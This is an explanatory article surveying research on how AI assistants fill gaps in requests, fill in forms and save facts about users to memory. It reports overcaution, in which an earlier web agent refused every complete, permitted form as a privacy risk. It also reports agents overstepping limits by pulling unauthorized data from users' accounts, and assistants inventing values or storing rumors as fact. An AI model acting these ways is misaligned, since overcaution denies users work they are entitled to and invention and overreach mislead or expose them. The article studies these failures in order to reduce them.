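Asking the user one question may not be enough. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model Kimi-k2.5 on about 3,200 workplace tasks in which the request left out key parameters. The model most often asked for only some of them, then frequently finished the task anyway. The paper suggests that it could infer enough to continue. But its tool calls were less accurate than when it had the full request, and its claims had less support in the tool results, so some of what it inferred was probably wrong. Kimi-k2.5 also played the user and the tools, so the result is weak evidence about real offices.

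An assistant can work out some missing parameters without asking the user. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) counts it as correct when a user says "fill up my car" and the model asks how many liters to add. But if the assistant could read the fuel gauge and the size of the tank, it should calculate the amount, because the user has already said how full the tank should be.

### Training a model to act on what is missing

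Lu and colleagues trained models to make this distinction. They took recorded examples of tool use and changed one condition at a time to produce five situations, each requiring a different response:

1. Everything needed is available, so the model should make the call.
2. Only the user has the missing value, so the model should ask.
3. A tool can supply the missing value, so the model should look it up.
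4. No available tool can do the job, so the model should decline.
5. The task is finished, so the model should stop.

Where possible, they paired each of the other four situations with a version of the first. The model earns a reward for completing the task correctly. It earns nothing if it makes the final call before obtaining a missing value, and 0.8 points if it asks for the value, receives it and then makes the right call without any unnecessary ones.

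That reward applies to the whole attempt, so it can't separate good reasoning from a bad call within one response. A second training signal scores each token. A frozen copy of the original model, which also sees an outline of the right actions for each version, estimates how likely the token would be in the current situation and in its pair. For the missing phone number, the score of token *y* is

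$$r = \log P(y \mid \text{number missing}) - \log P(y \mid \text{number given})$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the frozen copy gives a token in "I need to ask for the number" a probability of 0.6 when the number is missing and 0.3 when the user has given it. The score is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes that token more likely. A token that begins the call might have the opposite probabilities and score −0.69. Tokens that suit both situations equally score about zero.

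After training, Qwen3-8B's official score on BFCL's missing-parameter category rose from 37.9 to 48.8 percent. That score skips the turn where the model should ask, so it can't show whether the model asks more often. When2Call provides better evidence because it tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking and declining. The model's score on that test rose from 66.4 to 72.4 percent. Training with the task reward alone raised it to 71 percent, so most of the gain came from the constructed situations and the task reward, and little came from the token scores.

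The token scores mattered more in a test where the model had no tool available. The original model hallucinated in 59.8 percent of cases. Training on the task reward alone raised this to 62.2 percent, and adding the token scores lowered it to 56.1 percent. At that rate, a developer can't rely on training alone to keep invented values out of calls.

### Asking for a missing answer on a form

Some agents fill in web pages by clicking and typing as a person would. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft trained a family of such models. In one example from the training data, a user named Amanda Foster asks the agent to submit a partly anonymous performance review of Olga Petrova, with every rating set to "Meets expectations" except innovation, which should be "Unacceptable".

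The agent enters all of this and then reaches a required question about what Petrova could do better, which Foster hasn't told it. Writing "Olga should contribute more new ideas" because of the low rating for innovation would be a guess at what Foster thinks Petrova should change, and it would go into a colleague's review as Foster's opinion. The agent asks Foster what to write, enters her answer word for word and submits the form. It doesn't ask for permission again, because she already asked it to submit the form.

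When filling in a form, the agent should use the information the user has provided and ask for anything else the form requires instead of making it up, even if the user has already given permission to submit. If the user hasn't given permission, the agent should get it before submitting, even when the form is complete. The training examples vary permission to submit and the completeness of the answers separately.

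The data contains 8,505 successful runs on 133 real forms, with GPT-5.4 playing both the agent and the user. The agent asks at least one question in 71 percent of the runs. The runs without questions matter too, because an agent can also be too cautious. The earlier model, Fara-7B, treated nearly every form as a privacy risk, so it completed none of the test forms for which the user had supplied everything and given permission. A model trained on the new data completed about 80 percent of them.

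Awadallah and colleagues also had to correct their benchmark. The original version penalized an agent for stopping at a page for entering customer details, even when the agent could continue only by inventing them. The new version counts stopping there as a success.

### Looking where the user did not invite the agent to look

An agent can also fill a gap by searching the user's files, mail or accounts for the answer. This is often what the user wants, as when someone shares an insurance card so the agent can copy the number. But an agent working in a logged-in browser can often reach much more than the user offered for the task. A value it finds there isn't a guess and may be accurate, but the user never agreed to send it. It may also concern someone else, such as a relative or a traveling companion.

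In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three web-agent frameworks with six models on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The agents disclosed information without authorization at an average rate of about 37 percent. The tests were designed to provoke disclosure, so the rate on ordinary forms may well be lower. Telling the agents to use only authorized sources helped somewhat but often made them fail the task. A separate check of each field just before submission removed over 96 percent of the unauthorized disclosures without lowering the success rate any further.

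### A check before anything is sent

The same kind of check can catch invented values. It should run after the assistant has finished its work and before a letter, form or consequential call leaves the user's control. For each field, and for each claim in a passage of free text:

1. Find the source of the value. It can be the user's words, a record offered for this task, or a standard conversion or simple calculation from either.
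2. If there is no source, remove the value. Ask the user if the recipient requires it, and otherwise leave the field empty.
3. If the source is one that the user didn't offer for this task, remove the value and ask before using it.
4. Compare the wording with the source, and restore any dropped qualifier or changed number.
5. Remove anything about the user or another person that the recipient doesn't need.
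6. Show the user the final values, with any inferred ones marked, and get permission to send unless the user has already given it.

When a lookup fails, the assistant still has no source for the fact. This needs an explicit rule, because *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined the prompts supplied with nine production frameworks and found none that specifies what a model should do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. The rule must also leave the model an alternative to guessing. A prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) forbids inventing missing IDs, amounts and dates, but the setup forces the model to call the tool, so it can't stop to ask the user.

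Suppose the user who stepped on a nail asks the assistant to book a tetanus booster for next Tuesday and shares a photo of her insurance card. The clinic's form might come out of the check like this:

| Field | Value before the check | Source | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment date | Next Tuesday's date | Her request | Keep |
| Insurance number | The number on the card | The photo she shared | Keep, after comparing every digit |
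| Last tetanus shot (required) | 2021 | Inferred from her emergency room visit | Remove and ask |
| Drug allergies (required) | None | Nothing | Remove and ask |
| Emergency contact (optional) | Her sister's number | Her address book, which she didn't offer | Remove |
| Notes (optional) | "Nervous about needles" | Nothing | Remove |

If the user says she doesn't know when she had her last shot, the assistant can enter "not known". Entering that before asking her would have been a fabrication. If she doesn't answer the question about allergies, the assistant should save the form without sending it and tell her which field she needs to complete first.

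## Saving facts about the user to memory

A wrong note in an assistant's memory can affect every later conversation in which the assistant reads it, while a wrong value on a form goes to one clinic or employer. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and adds, "I might be a bit lactose intolerant, so go easy on the cream." Three months later, the assistant helps her fill in a hospital form and enters "lactose intolerant" under medical conditions. A check for the source of each value might well pass this entry because the assistant copied it from a saved note, even though the assistant made the mistake when it wrote that note.

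### From a remark to a stored fact

A memory write is the step in which an assistant shortens conversation into a stored note. Products differ in the details, but her remark would typically go through these stages:

1. **Select.** A language model reads the conversation and picks out what may be useful later. One evening's recipe probably won't be, but a dietary restriction will.
2. **Shorten.** The model rewrites the selected part as a short statement that makes sense on its own: "User is lactose intolerant." This drops "might", "a bit" and the request for less cream.
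3. **Store.** The program files the note apart from the conversation. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete the memory made from it, as Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, points out.
4. **Retrieve.** In a later conversation, the program adds the note to the text that the model reads. The model usually sees only the note, so it can't tell that the user was unsure.

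Most of the damage happens in the second stage. A note about lactose has to mention lactose, but it still makes sense without the word "might", so the uncertainty is easily lost.

Some systems store a record with fixed fields instead of a sentence. In an example from *NeuSymMS* (2026), a user mentions a move to Toronto and a new job, and the model saves one record of the city, with a confidence of 0.95, and another of the employer, with a confidence of 0.9. A score like this could preserve some of the doubt about lactose, but a later reader couldn't tell whether 0.6 meant that the user was unsure about her digestion or that the model was unsure what she meant.

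*MemGuard* (2026) uses a simpler true-or-false field, "uncertain". Its instructions also tell the model to skip "unverified inferences" when it looks for facts it missed the first time.

### What ChatGPT has saved about real users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied data that 80 ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe had requested from OpenAI and donated. The data included 2,050 memory entries, which came from 65 of the users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember" or "save" and found an explicit request in 4 percent of cases, so ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent without being asked.

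GPT-4o labeled 52 percent of the entries as containing psychological information about the user, a broad category. Almost three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal. One entry describes a user's fear of failure in career decisions, and another records that a user compared their own hair to a basket of bananas.

Dash and colleagues also report that 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that 91 percent of participants had at least one such entry. Names and details of economic, social or cultural identity were the most common kinds. The paper later calls the 28 percent figure the share of sensitive entries, but data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health, appeared in 7 percent of entries and affected 54 percent of participants. All these figures are approximate,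 because GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched those of the human annotators only 74 percent of the time.

Garimella used GPT-5 to label a larger and more international sample of 12,112 memories from 766 users. Only 0.6 percent showed any sign that the user had asked for them to be saved. About 65 percent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, such as a wish for concise replies.

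The rest included some accurate entries that ChatGPT should not have saved. One contained a student's database username and password, which the student had pasted in to get help with homework. Another listed six psychiatric and other medicines, most with doses. More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified someone else, such as a child or a former partner. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that may contain errors, and doesn't report how many memories were inferred.

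### Why memories have more support than generated text

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of memories are "directly grounded" in what the user said. In MirageBench, an average of 41.6 percent of claims about the user rested on a stereotype or on nothing. The two results don't conflict, partly because they measure support differently.

The measure is the percentage of words in a memory that also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories. The original remark contains only two of the four words in "User is lactose intolerant", but "is" will appear elsewhere in the history, and so will "user", because many of ChatGPT's memories begin with it. The memory would therefore score 100 percent even though it dropped "might" and "a bit". The measure checks only the words in the memory, so a missing hedge doesn't lower the score. When the researchers compared each memory with only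 the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47 percent.

They also had GPT-4o rate how well the user's history supported each memory, which is closer to what MirageBench measured. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. One of the weakly supported memories was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after a request for "bands like Nirvana". Some ratings may be too low because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others may be too high because an earlier memory counted as support even if it was wrong.

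That leaves about 9 percent with little or no support, far below 41.6 percent. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks. In MirageBench, models did well at listing what follows from a user's remarks, and writing a memory is more like that than like describing an apartment they know nothing about.

The 65 users had an average of 32 entries each, so nine percent works out to an average of about three entries per user with little or no support. ChatGPT could use any of them in many later replies. Even an accurate memory can lead to guesses, as when a model invents a modern apartment for a user based on their saved occupation.

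### Invented notes and lost hedges

Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, distinguishes memory notes that state something false or unfounded from notes that keep the claim but lose its hedge, source or scope. Kwon had a model write notes from the emails of the energy company Enron and labeled 101 of them. Of the 29 bad notes, 27 contained a wrong, invented or inferred claim, and two had lost a hedge or something similar. One of the 27 read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the email had asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report.

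In the conversations that Kwon wrote to contain hearsay, by contrast, 11 of 20 bad notes had lost the hedge, source or scope. People talking to an assistant about their health or plans probably hedge more than people writing business email, but nobody has measured where they fall between these two samples. The labels are also noisy. Kwon was the only labeler and gave the same label only 70 percent of the time on a second pass.

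A model asked only for a general check of the notes may not notice when a note leaves out the user's uncertainty. Kwon gave two Claude models 44 notes, 20 of them misleading, and asked whether each note would mislead a later reader. The smaller model caught 6 of the 20 and the larger one caught 10. Their explanations show that they often approved a note because its "core fact" had survived. A program that looked for missing words such as "probably" caught 19, but about a quarter of the notes it flagged were not misleading. It also caught only 29 percent of cases with phrasings outside its word lists. Designers who use a model to check notes should therefore ask it directly whether the user sounded less sure than the note does.

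Some invented notes come from the assistant's own replies. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems on long conversations with 20 simulated users. In one example, the assistant claims to remember that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies by thanking Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

Chen and colleagues planted many such false details in the assistant's turns and had the user neither confirm nor deny them. In the shorter version of the test, the systems stored between 19 and 55 percent of these details. Memobase, the most resistant system, also missed 85 percent of the facts it should have saved, so it may just have been saving very little. None of the five systems scored above 62 percent for the overall accuracy of its notes.

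The same thing could happen with the pasta recipe. The assistant might reply, "Since you're lactose intolerant, I've used oat cream," and the user might just say thanks. The conversation now contains a flat statement that the user is lactose intolerant, which a model can save almost word for word even though the user never said so.

### What happens after the hedge has gone

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, compared a store that keeps each message word for word with two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to rewrite conversation as short facts. Kwon gave them five versions of a remark about an invented colleague, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Both products turned all five into flat statements that Alice had been promoted.

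Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but these five are casual rather than doubtful, and none contains a word like "might". The scoring also favored the word-for-word store, because the "user:" label before each message counted as naming a source.

A test in *FACTWASH* gives better evidence about hedges. Kwon gave mem0 ten remarks containing hedges or hearsay, including "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg." mem0 recorded that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which stated the rumor as fact and added a date that nobody had supplied. Two of the ten remarks produced no note, and the word-checking program flagged five of the other eight.

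A note can also mislead when the user's remark was true and confident but the facts later changed. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on conversations that mention Alice's promotion early on and then move to other subjects. When a later message said that she had lost her admin access, both products updated their notes, and an agent that used the notes to decide on access requests wrongly approved none of 16. When she lost her access but nobody told the assistant, both products kept the promotion in their notes in all four conversations. The agent then wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

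In one of these conversations, LangMem recorded that Alice "was promoted to admin last week", which becomes misleading once the week is over. Mem0 estimated the date, but the agent seldom treated it as a reason to check.

Kwon then put differently worded notes directly in front of five models. All the notes said or suggested that Alice was an admin, and all were false:

| Wording of the note | Requests wrongly approved |
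|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% for every model |
| The same claim, attributed to a user | 47 to 81% |
| The same claim, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% for every model |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0 to 40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0 to 40% |
| Recorded as an admin but never verified | 0 to 1% |

The models responded mainly to how confident the wording was, and the named source made little difference. However, four of the five models treated the hedged statement "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the unhedged version.

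Adding a warning to a flat statement did not work reliably. In a separate test, the models wrongly approved 77 percent of requests when the note had no warning. Adding a warning that the entry was old and unconfirmed lowered the rate to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it stayed at 77 percent for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5. The form of the label matters too. Kwon (2026) found in *Explicit, Not Longer* that labeled fields survive further shortening better than remarks in brackets.

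When a stronger warning told the models not to trust the note and to refer the decision to someone else, the wrong approvals stopped, but the models also referred every decision when the note was correct. When the three models tested could check the note against a staff directory, they all made the right decision every time. The directory was always accurate, so the test doesn't show what happens when both sources are out of date. For the lactose note, the natural second source is the user, and the assistant could ask her before it fills in the hospital form.

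Changing the instructions for writing notes also helped. Kwon told the model to keep any hedge and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". Wrong approvals based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 percent, and the model still recorded confident statements as confident. Keeping the hedge shouldn't make a note harder to find, because in the kind of search mem0 used, "probably an admin" matched the flat statement about as closely as a confident paraphrase did.

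These are constructed settings with an invented colleague and only a few conversations each, so the percentages don't show how often real assistants make such mistakes. Access requests also have a clear right answer, unlike most uses of memory.

### Which remarks an agent saves

How a user phrases a remark strongly affects whether an assistant saves it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which decide what to write to memory. They presented each claim in four ways: as a passing opinion, as a note the user had written, as a fact about the situation, and as a procedure for future tasks.

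Hermes-Agent saved the claim in 74 percent of runs when it was phrased as a note, 57 percent when it was phrased as a procedure, and 23 percent when it was phrased as an opinion. OpenClaw saved 77 percent of procedures and 7 percent of opinions. If the same pattern holds for health remarks, an agent will probably save "Note: no dairy in my recipes" but is fairly unlikely to save "I might be a bit lactose intolerant." Such an agent already takes some account of how sure the user sounds.

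Mao and colleagues report that in 38.8 percent of runs, the agent recorded a user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a stable preference or a background fact. (The exact denominator is unclear, because for one model this rate is higher than the rate of saving.) In 25 percent, the note left out that the claim came from the user.

One user in the test insists that throwing belongings away is never right and wants to catalog and keep everything, a method the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as the user's preferred method. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalog every item. The agent's note records a preference the user stated, not a guess, but the agent then applies that preference to someone else.

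Averaged over four measures, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent when it hadn't. Some claims are easier for a model to agree with, which could raise both saving and later use. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the rate of later reliance was still 28.4 percentage points higher when the agent had saved the claim. In the one model they tried it on, a strong instruction not to save such claims reduced saving by about two-fifths, and later reliance fell by about six percentage points.

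### Inferences that accumulate

A user who finds one badly supported note can easily delete it, but deleting a hundred is harder. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot alongside the main MirageBench test to see how fast inferred notes build up. Each of the twelve models started with three facts about a user, then received eight messages and updated its memory after each one. GPT-5.5 averaged 18.5 inferred attributes in memory after the first message and 125 after the eighth. GPT-5.4 nano ended with 15, about as many as it had at the start, because it replaced most of its notes at each update.

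The setup encouraged long lists. The prompt included the instruction "Do not remove earlier entries unless the new message directly contradicts them." It also provided a memory with headings for personality traits, demographics and predictions, which encourage inference. There were only two personas. Sun and colleagues counted the inferred attributes without grading them, so some of the 125 may be reasonable. The differences between models are more informative than the totals, since every model had the same instructions.

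The prompt allowed models to delete a memory only when the user contradicted it, but Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference for this reason. For example, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" from the second message and kept it after the seventh, in which the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Designers therefore can't count on later conversations to correct the memory, and have to be strict about what the model saves.

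### What to save

An assistant needs to be much more confident in a guess that it will use repeatedly. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the user is lactose intolerant, and that an unnecessary dairy-free recipe bothers her as much as answering two questions. For one recipe, assuming she is intolerant would bother her on average as much as answering 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 questions, which is less than asking her one. Over 30 recipes, the average rises to 12 questions, while the assistant would still need to ask only one.

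An assistant can save a fact without qualification if the user stated it without hedging and it is likely to matter again. The same goes for standing instructions, such as a request for short replies. The note should stay close to the user's words. It should also include the date and replace phrases like "last week" with calendar dates, because even a clearly stated fact may be outdated by the time the assistant uses it.

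When an assistant saves a note about the user, it should record if the user was unsure, repeating someone else's claim, or giving an opinion. The doubt belongs in the main statement ("User suspects that…"), since models often ignored a warning placed next to a confident statement. The assistant should not save an inference the user hasn't confirmed unless it is clearly useful, and then the note should include the remark it came from.

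The assistant should not save its own guesses, even if the user let them pass. Nor should it save conclusions drawn from a single request, material that the user supplied only for a task, passwords, or details about other people that the user hasn't asked it to keep. Here is how these rules apply to some typical cases:

| What happened | What to save |
|---|---|
| The user says, "I'm vegetarian." | "User is vegetarian (stated May 2026)." |
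| The user says, "I'll move to Leeds in June if I get the job." | "In April 2026, user planned to move to Leeds in June if they got a job there." |
| The user says, "My boss thinks I'd make a good manager." | "User said in May 2026 that their boss thinks they would make a good manager," if the user wants career advice; otherwise nothing |
| The user says that throwing things away is always wrong. | "User believes that throwing belongings away is wrong," for advice about the user's own home |
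| The user asks for bands like Nirvana. | Nothing |
| The user asks for one translation into French. | Nothing |
| The assistant describes the user's apartment as modern, and the user doesn't object. | Nothing |
| The user pastes in a password to get help with an error. | Nothing |

The remark about lactose needs more care because it concerns health, and the law may protect even a suspicion about someone's health. The assistant can leave out the cream without saving anything. If remembering the remark would be useful, the assistant should first ask, "Would you like me to remember that you might be lactose intolerant?" She might say no, or explain that only milk bothers her. If she simply says yes, the note should read, "In March 2026, user said she might be a bit lactose intolerant and asked for less cream." When the hospital form comes up in June, that wording will give the assistant a reason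 to ask her before it enters a diagnosis.

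## Marking inferred claims as inferred

An assistant that writes the note "user said she might be a bit lactose intolerant" has chosen to include the doubt. English speakers can add "I guess" or "they say", but a sentence is complete without these phrases. In some languages, the grammar requires speakers to mark how they know something, a feature called evidentiality. In Tariana, an Amazonian language, "the dog bit the man" needs a suffix to show whether the speaker saw it happen, heard it, assumed it or learned of it from someone else (Aikhenvald, 2004).

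De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* reports such markers in 237 of 418 languages, although other estimates are closer to a quarter. Aikhenvald's *Evidentials* (2015) gives an example from Nheêngatú, another Amazonian language. If you saw Aldevan leave, you can simply say that he went fishing. If his aunt hears this from you and tells a friend, she adds the word *paá* to show that she didn't see him go.

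Some languages also distinguish between an inference from visible results and an assumption based on general reasoning. An assistant makes both. It may infer from a user's restaurant orders that she is vegetarian, or assume from her job that her apartment is modern. In English, "you must be vegetarian" could express either.

English doesn't require writers to mark a claim as inferred, so a model can delete the mark when it shortens a note and still have a grammatical sentence. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that information about sources is usually lost first. A designer can make the mark compulsory by giving it its own field.

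### A record with four fields

A provenance label is a tag on a stored claim that shows where it came from and how certain it is. Kwon, in *Explicit, Not Longer*, uses a record with four fields: the claim, its source, its certainty and the date when it held. Here are three records with the same claim:

| Field | Stated | Inferred | Second-hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | User is vegetarian | User is vegetarian | User is vegetarian |
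| Source | User, in conversation | Assistant, from two restaurant orders | User's sister, in an email about a family dinner |
| Certainty | Asserted | Inferred | Reported, not confirmed |
| Date | May 4, 2026 | Orders of May 9 and 23, 2026 | May 12, 2026 |

Without the last three fields, nobody could tell these records apart. The second-hand claim is also inferred, since the user never said it, but it should have its own mark because the assistant can name the person who said it.

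Kwon's certainty field has four values: asserted, hedged, rumor and unverified. They describe how sure the source was, not how sure the model is. None of them fits a conclusion the assistant reached by itself, so an assistant that stores inferences needs "inferred" as a fifth value.

The record should also point to its evidence. *BehaviorMem* (2026), a system that builds memory from shopping logs, stores what a person did separately from what it infers, and links each inference to the behavior behind it. If the vegetarian user later explains that one order was for a friend, the assistant can drop the inference and keep the orders. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) adds a second date, so a program can distinguish when something happened from when someone recorded it.

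References also keep an assistant from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose it writes a meal plan based on the two orders and later saves a note based on the meal plan. Its records now agree, but they all trace back to the same two orders. Under the rules in *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026), records count as independent support only if they trace back to different original sources.

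A model usually has to fill in the fields, and it can make mistakes. In a pilot of ten notes, Kwon's model completed all four fields every time. A simple program can catch some errors, for example by rejecting "asserted" when the original remark contains a hedge, but it misses hedges it doesn't recognize. For user claims, a designer could make "inferred" the default and allow "asserted" only if the model copies the user's supporting words into the record. A program can check that those words appear in the conversation, but not that they support the claim.

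The format also works badly when sources disagree, because two accounts have to share one source field. Storing the user's statement and her sister's email as separate records would avoid this, although Kwon did not test that fix.

### Whether labels survive shortening

Memory systems often shorten their notes again to save space. To find out which marks survive, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms. One claim was that a patient is allergic to penicillin, which the patient's son reported and the records did not confirm. One form gave the source and certainty on separate labeled lines, and the other gave them in brackets after the claim.

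A model then shortened eight notes, one of which was the claim, to a total of 25 or 12 words. The same model, without seeing the original, judged whether the result presented the claim as fact, presented it as uncertain, or left it out. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the shortened notes preserved the claim's certainty in 30.3 percent of trials with labels and 14.4 percent with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 percent.

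So even with labels, Haiku lost most of the marks. How much that matters depends on what happened to the claim, because a guess that disappears from memory does less harm than one that stays as a plain fact. Kwon's counts for Haiku work out as follows:

| What happened to the claim | Labeled fields | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with its certainty | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Kept as a plain fact | 14.4% | 22.2% |
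| Dropped altogether | 55.3% | 63.3% |

Of the claims Haiku kept, it presented 61 percent of the bracketed ones as plain facts, compared with 32 percent of the labeled ones.

Kwon then changed one feature at a time. Removing the labels but keeping the separate lines lowered survival by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Padding the bracketed note with an irrelevant sentence until it was longer than the labeled one did not help on either model. Full sentences such as "This came from the patient's son" did about as well as labels, though the test was too imprecise to show that the two are equally good. Labels also have the advantage that a program can check them.

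Both models are Claude models, and the word limits were severe. With looser limits, the difference was small. Kwon also lists nine findings withdrawn from earlier drafts, including three headline findings. One withdrawn finding, that Sonnet showed no benefit from labels, came from a test with only ten claims. The main result has held up better. Kwon published a prediction before testing 60 new claims on Haiku, and labels again did better, by 28.6 to 13.1 percent. It is less clear why labels help, since the wording of the note mattered a lot on Haiku and hardly at all on Sonnet.

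A designer can avoid much of this problem by never letting the model rewrite the label that gives a claim's source, certainty and date. A program can store those fields in separate database columns, give the model only the claim to shorten, and reattach the fields whenever a model reads the claim.

### When a model ignores the label

A label does no good if the model ignores it. In Kwon's test with access requests, an "unverified" warning changed nothing for two of five models. A designer can have the surrounding software enforce the label.

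Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared the two approaches. Six models did simulated office work, such as paying suppliers, over 60 sessions. Some of the documents they read contained false details, such as a wrong bank account. In one condition, notes had no labels. In another, the model could see whether a note came from the user or from an outside document. In the third, software also stopped the model from acting on an outside note until the user confirmed it. The table gives the percentage of false details that later led to a wrong action:

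| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In all 990 cases where a model had both a user's statement and an outside note and used one of them, it used the user's statement. Problems arose when models were asked to act with only outside notes. Llama relied on the notes in 347 of 349 cases and Terra in 145 of 214, while the two Claude models and Gemini never did.

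An assistant seldom infers a fact that the user has already stated, so an inferred claim is often all it has on a subject. Labels alone failed in that situation. Motwani's labels marked outside documents rather than the assistant's own inferences, but a model that acts on a labeled email when it has no better source may well act on a labeled guess too.

Enforcement has a price. Without any false details in the documents, the share of requests that the models completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86 percent for all six, from between 89 and 100 percent. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the software stored it as the user's own statement. (The simulated user always knew the answer, and the few errors left on Llama came from confirmations that this user wrongly approved.)

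The careful models interrupted users even more when the system showed labels without enforcing them. Gemini completed only 70 percent of requests without asking the user. The system had merged users' answers with older outside notes and given the result the less trusted label, so Gemini asked again. More than half of its exchanges with users were about something they had already told it. A memory system should therefore keep confirmed and unconfirmed claims separate when it consolidates its notes.

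### Rules for what an inferred claim may do

Each label needs to specify which uses it permits, as the labels in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) do. A calendar, for instance, can establish that the user is free on Tuesday afternoon, but not that she intends to book something then. In the researchers' full test, saved labels cut unauthorized actions from 16.9 percent to zero, with almost no change in the share of legitimate tasks completed. That result depended on the model following the labels it was shown, and the researchers had chosen that model partly because it followed them best in an earlier trial, so other models may do worse.

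*SAFE-Mem* (2026) applies the check when the system searches its memory, so it retrieves a claim only for uses that the claim's label supports. Such a system would never give a guessed allergy to a model filling in a hospital form.

He and Yu add a rule that a model's guess may be relabeled as a hypothesis, but never as a reported or observed fact. In 24 hand-written cases, their software blocked all 19 unsupported statements, while a simpler rule based only on source tags let 18 through. They tested the logic of the rules without a language model, so the result doesn't show how well a model would extract claims for the software to check.

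For facts that are not sensitive, a simple set of rules might look like this:

| Use | Stated | Inferred | Second-hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to suggest first | Use it | Use it | Use it |
| Mentioning it in a reply | State it | Give the evidence | Name the source |
| Filling in a form or making a booking | Use it if it is still current | Ask first | Ask first |
| Inferring something else about the user | Use it | Don't use it | Don't use it |

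The last row prevents chains of guesses. Suppose an assistant is 80 percent sure that a user is vegetarian, and 80 percent of vegetarians would like a certain cookbook. The chance that she is a vegetarian who would like it is only 64 percent, but someone reading a note that mentioned only the cookbook would assume 80. Chains like this could grow long, because most models in Sun and colleagues' MirageBench pilot kept adding inferred attributes and seldom removed any.

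Users could also set such rules themselves, but they may misjudge what a rule does. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni and Shahid, 2026) describes an editor for a remembered event, such as buying a desk for a temporary workspace. The user decides whether the assistant may mention the desk and whether it may use the purchase for recommendations. The editor never lets a single purchase count as a lasting preference or a personality trait.

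In a pilot, 20 acquaintances of the researchers chose a rule for recommendations and saw one use it allowed and one it blocked. They then predicted whether the rule would apply to a lamp for the same workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten were wrong or unsure about at least one of these. Every possible rule would have blocked the blocked example, so it didn't help them tell the rules apart. An editor should instead show a case whose outcome depends on which rule the user chooses, such as the bookcase.

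### Wording an inferred claim in a reply

When the assistant mentions an inferred claim, its wording has to carry the label to the user. It might put the vegetarian claim in three ways:

- "You're vegetarian." The user can't tell this from something she said herself, so the wording suits only a stated claim.
- "You seem to be vegetarian." This admits some doubt but gives no reason for the belief.
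- "You ordered vegetarian twice, so I assumed it." The user can see both the evidence and the step beyond it.

The last wording shows her how thin the evidence is. If one order was for a friend, she can say so, so that the assistant doesn't draw other conclusions from the same meal.

The reason given has to be real, unlike the false "You mentioned" that the assistant described earlier put in its questions. A program should therefore take the reason from the record's source field, or at least check that the two orders exist.

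Often the assistant doesn't need to describe the user. If it says "Here are six restaurants, with vegetarian places first", she can see how it ordered the list and ask for a different order.

### Whether hedges work

A hedge such as "seem" or "probably" is shorter than a reason, but it helps only if the model uses it consistently and the reader understands it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes 2025 findings that models often hedge too little, because they favor sounding helpful and decisive, and that they use hedging words inconsistently. It also cites a 2025 study in which models explained probabilities less often when a situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when a user most needs to know that a claim is a guess. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds that the meaning of "I think" and "probably" depends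 heavily on context, and that models' use of such terms often doesn't match their internal confidence.

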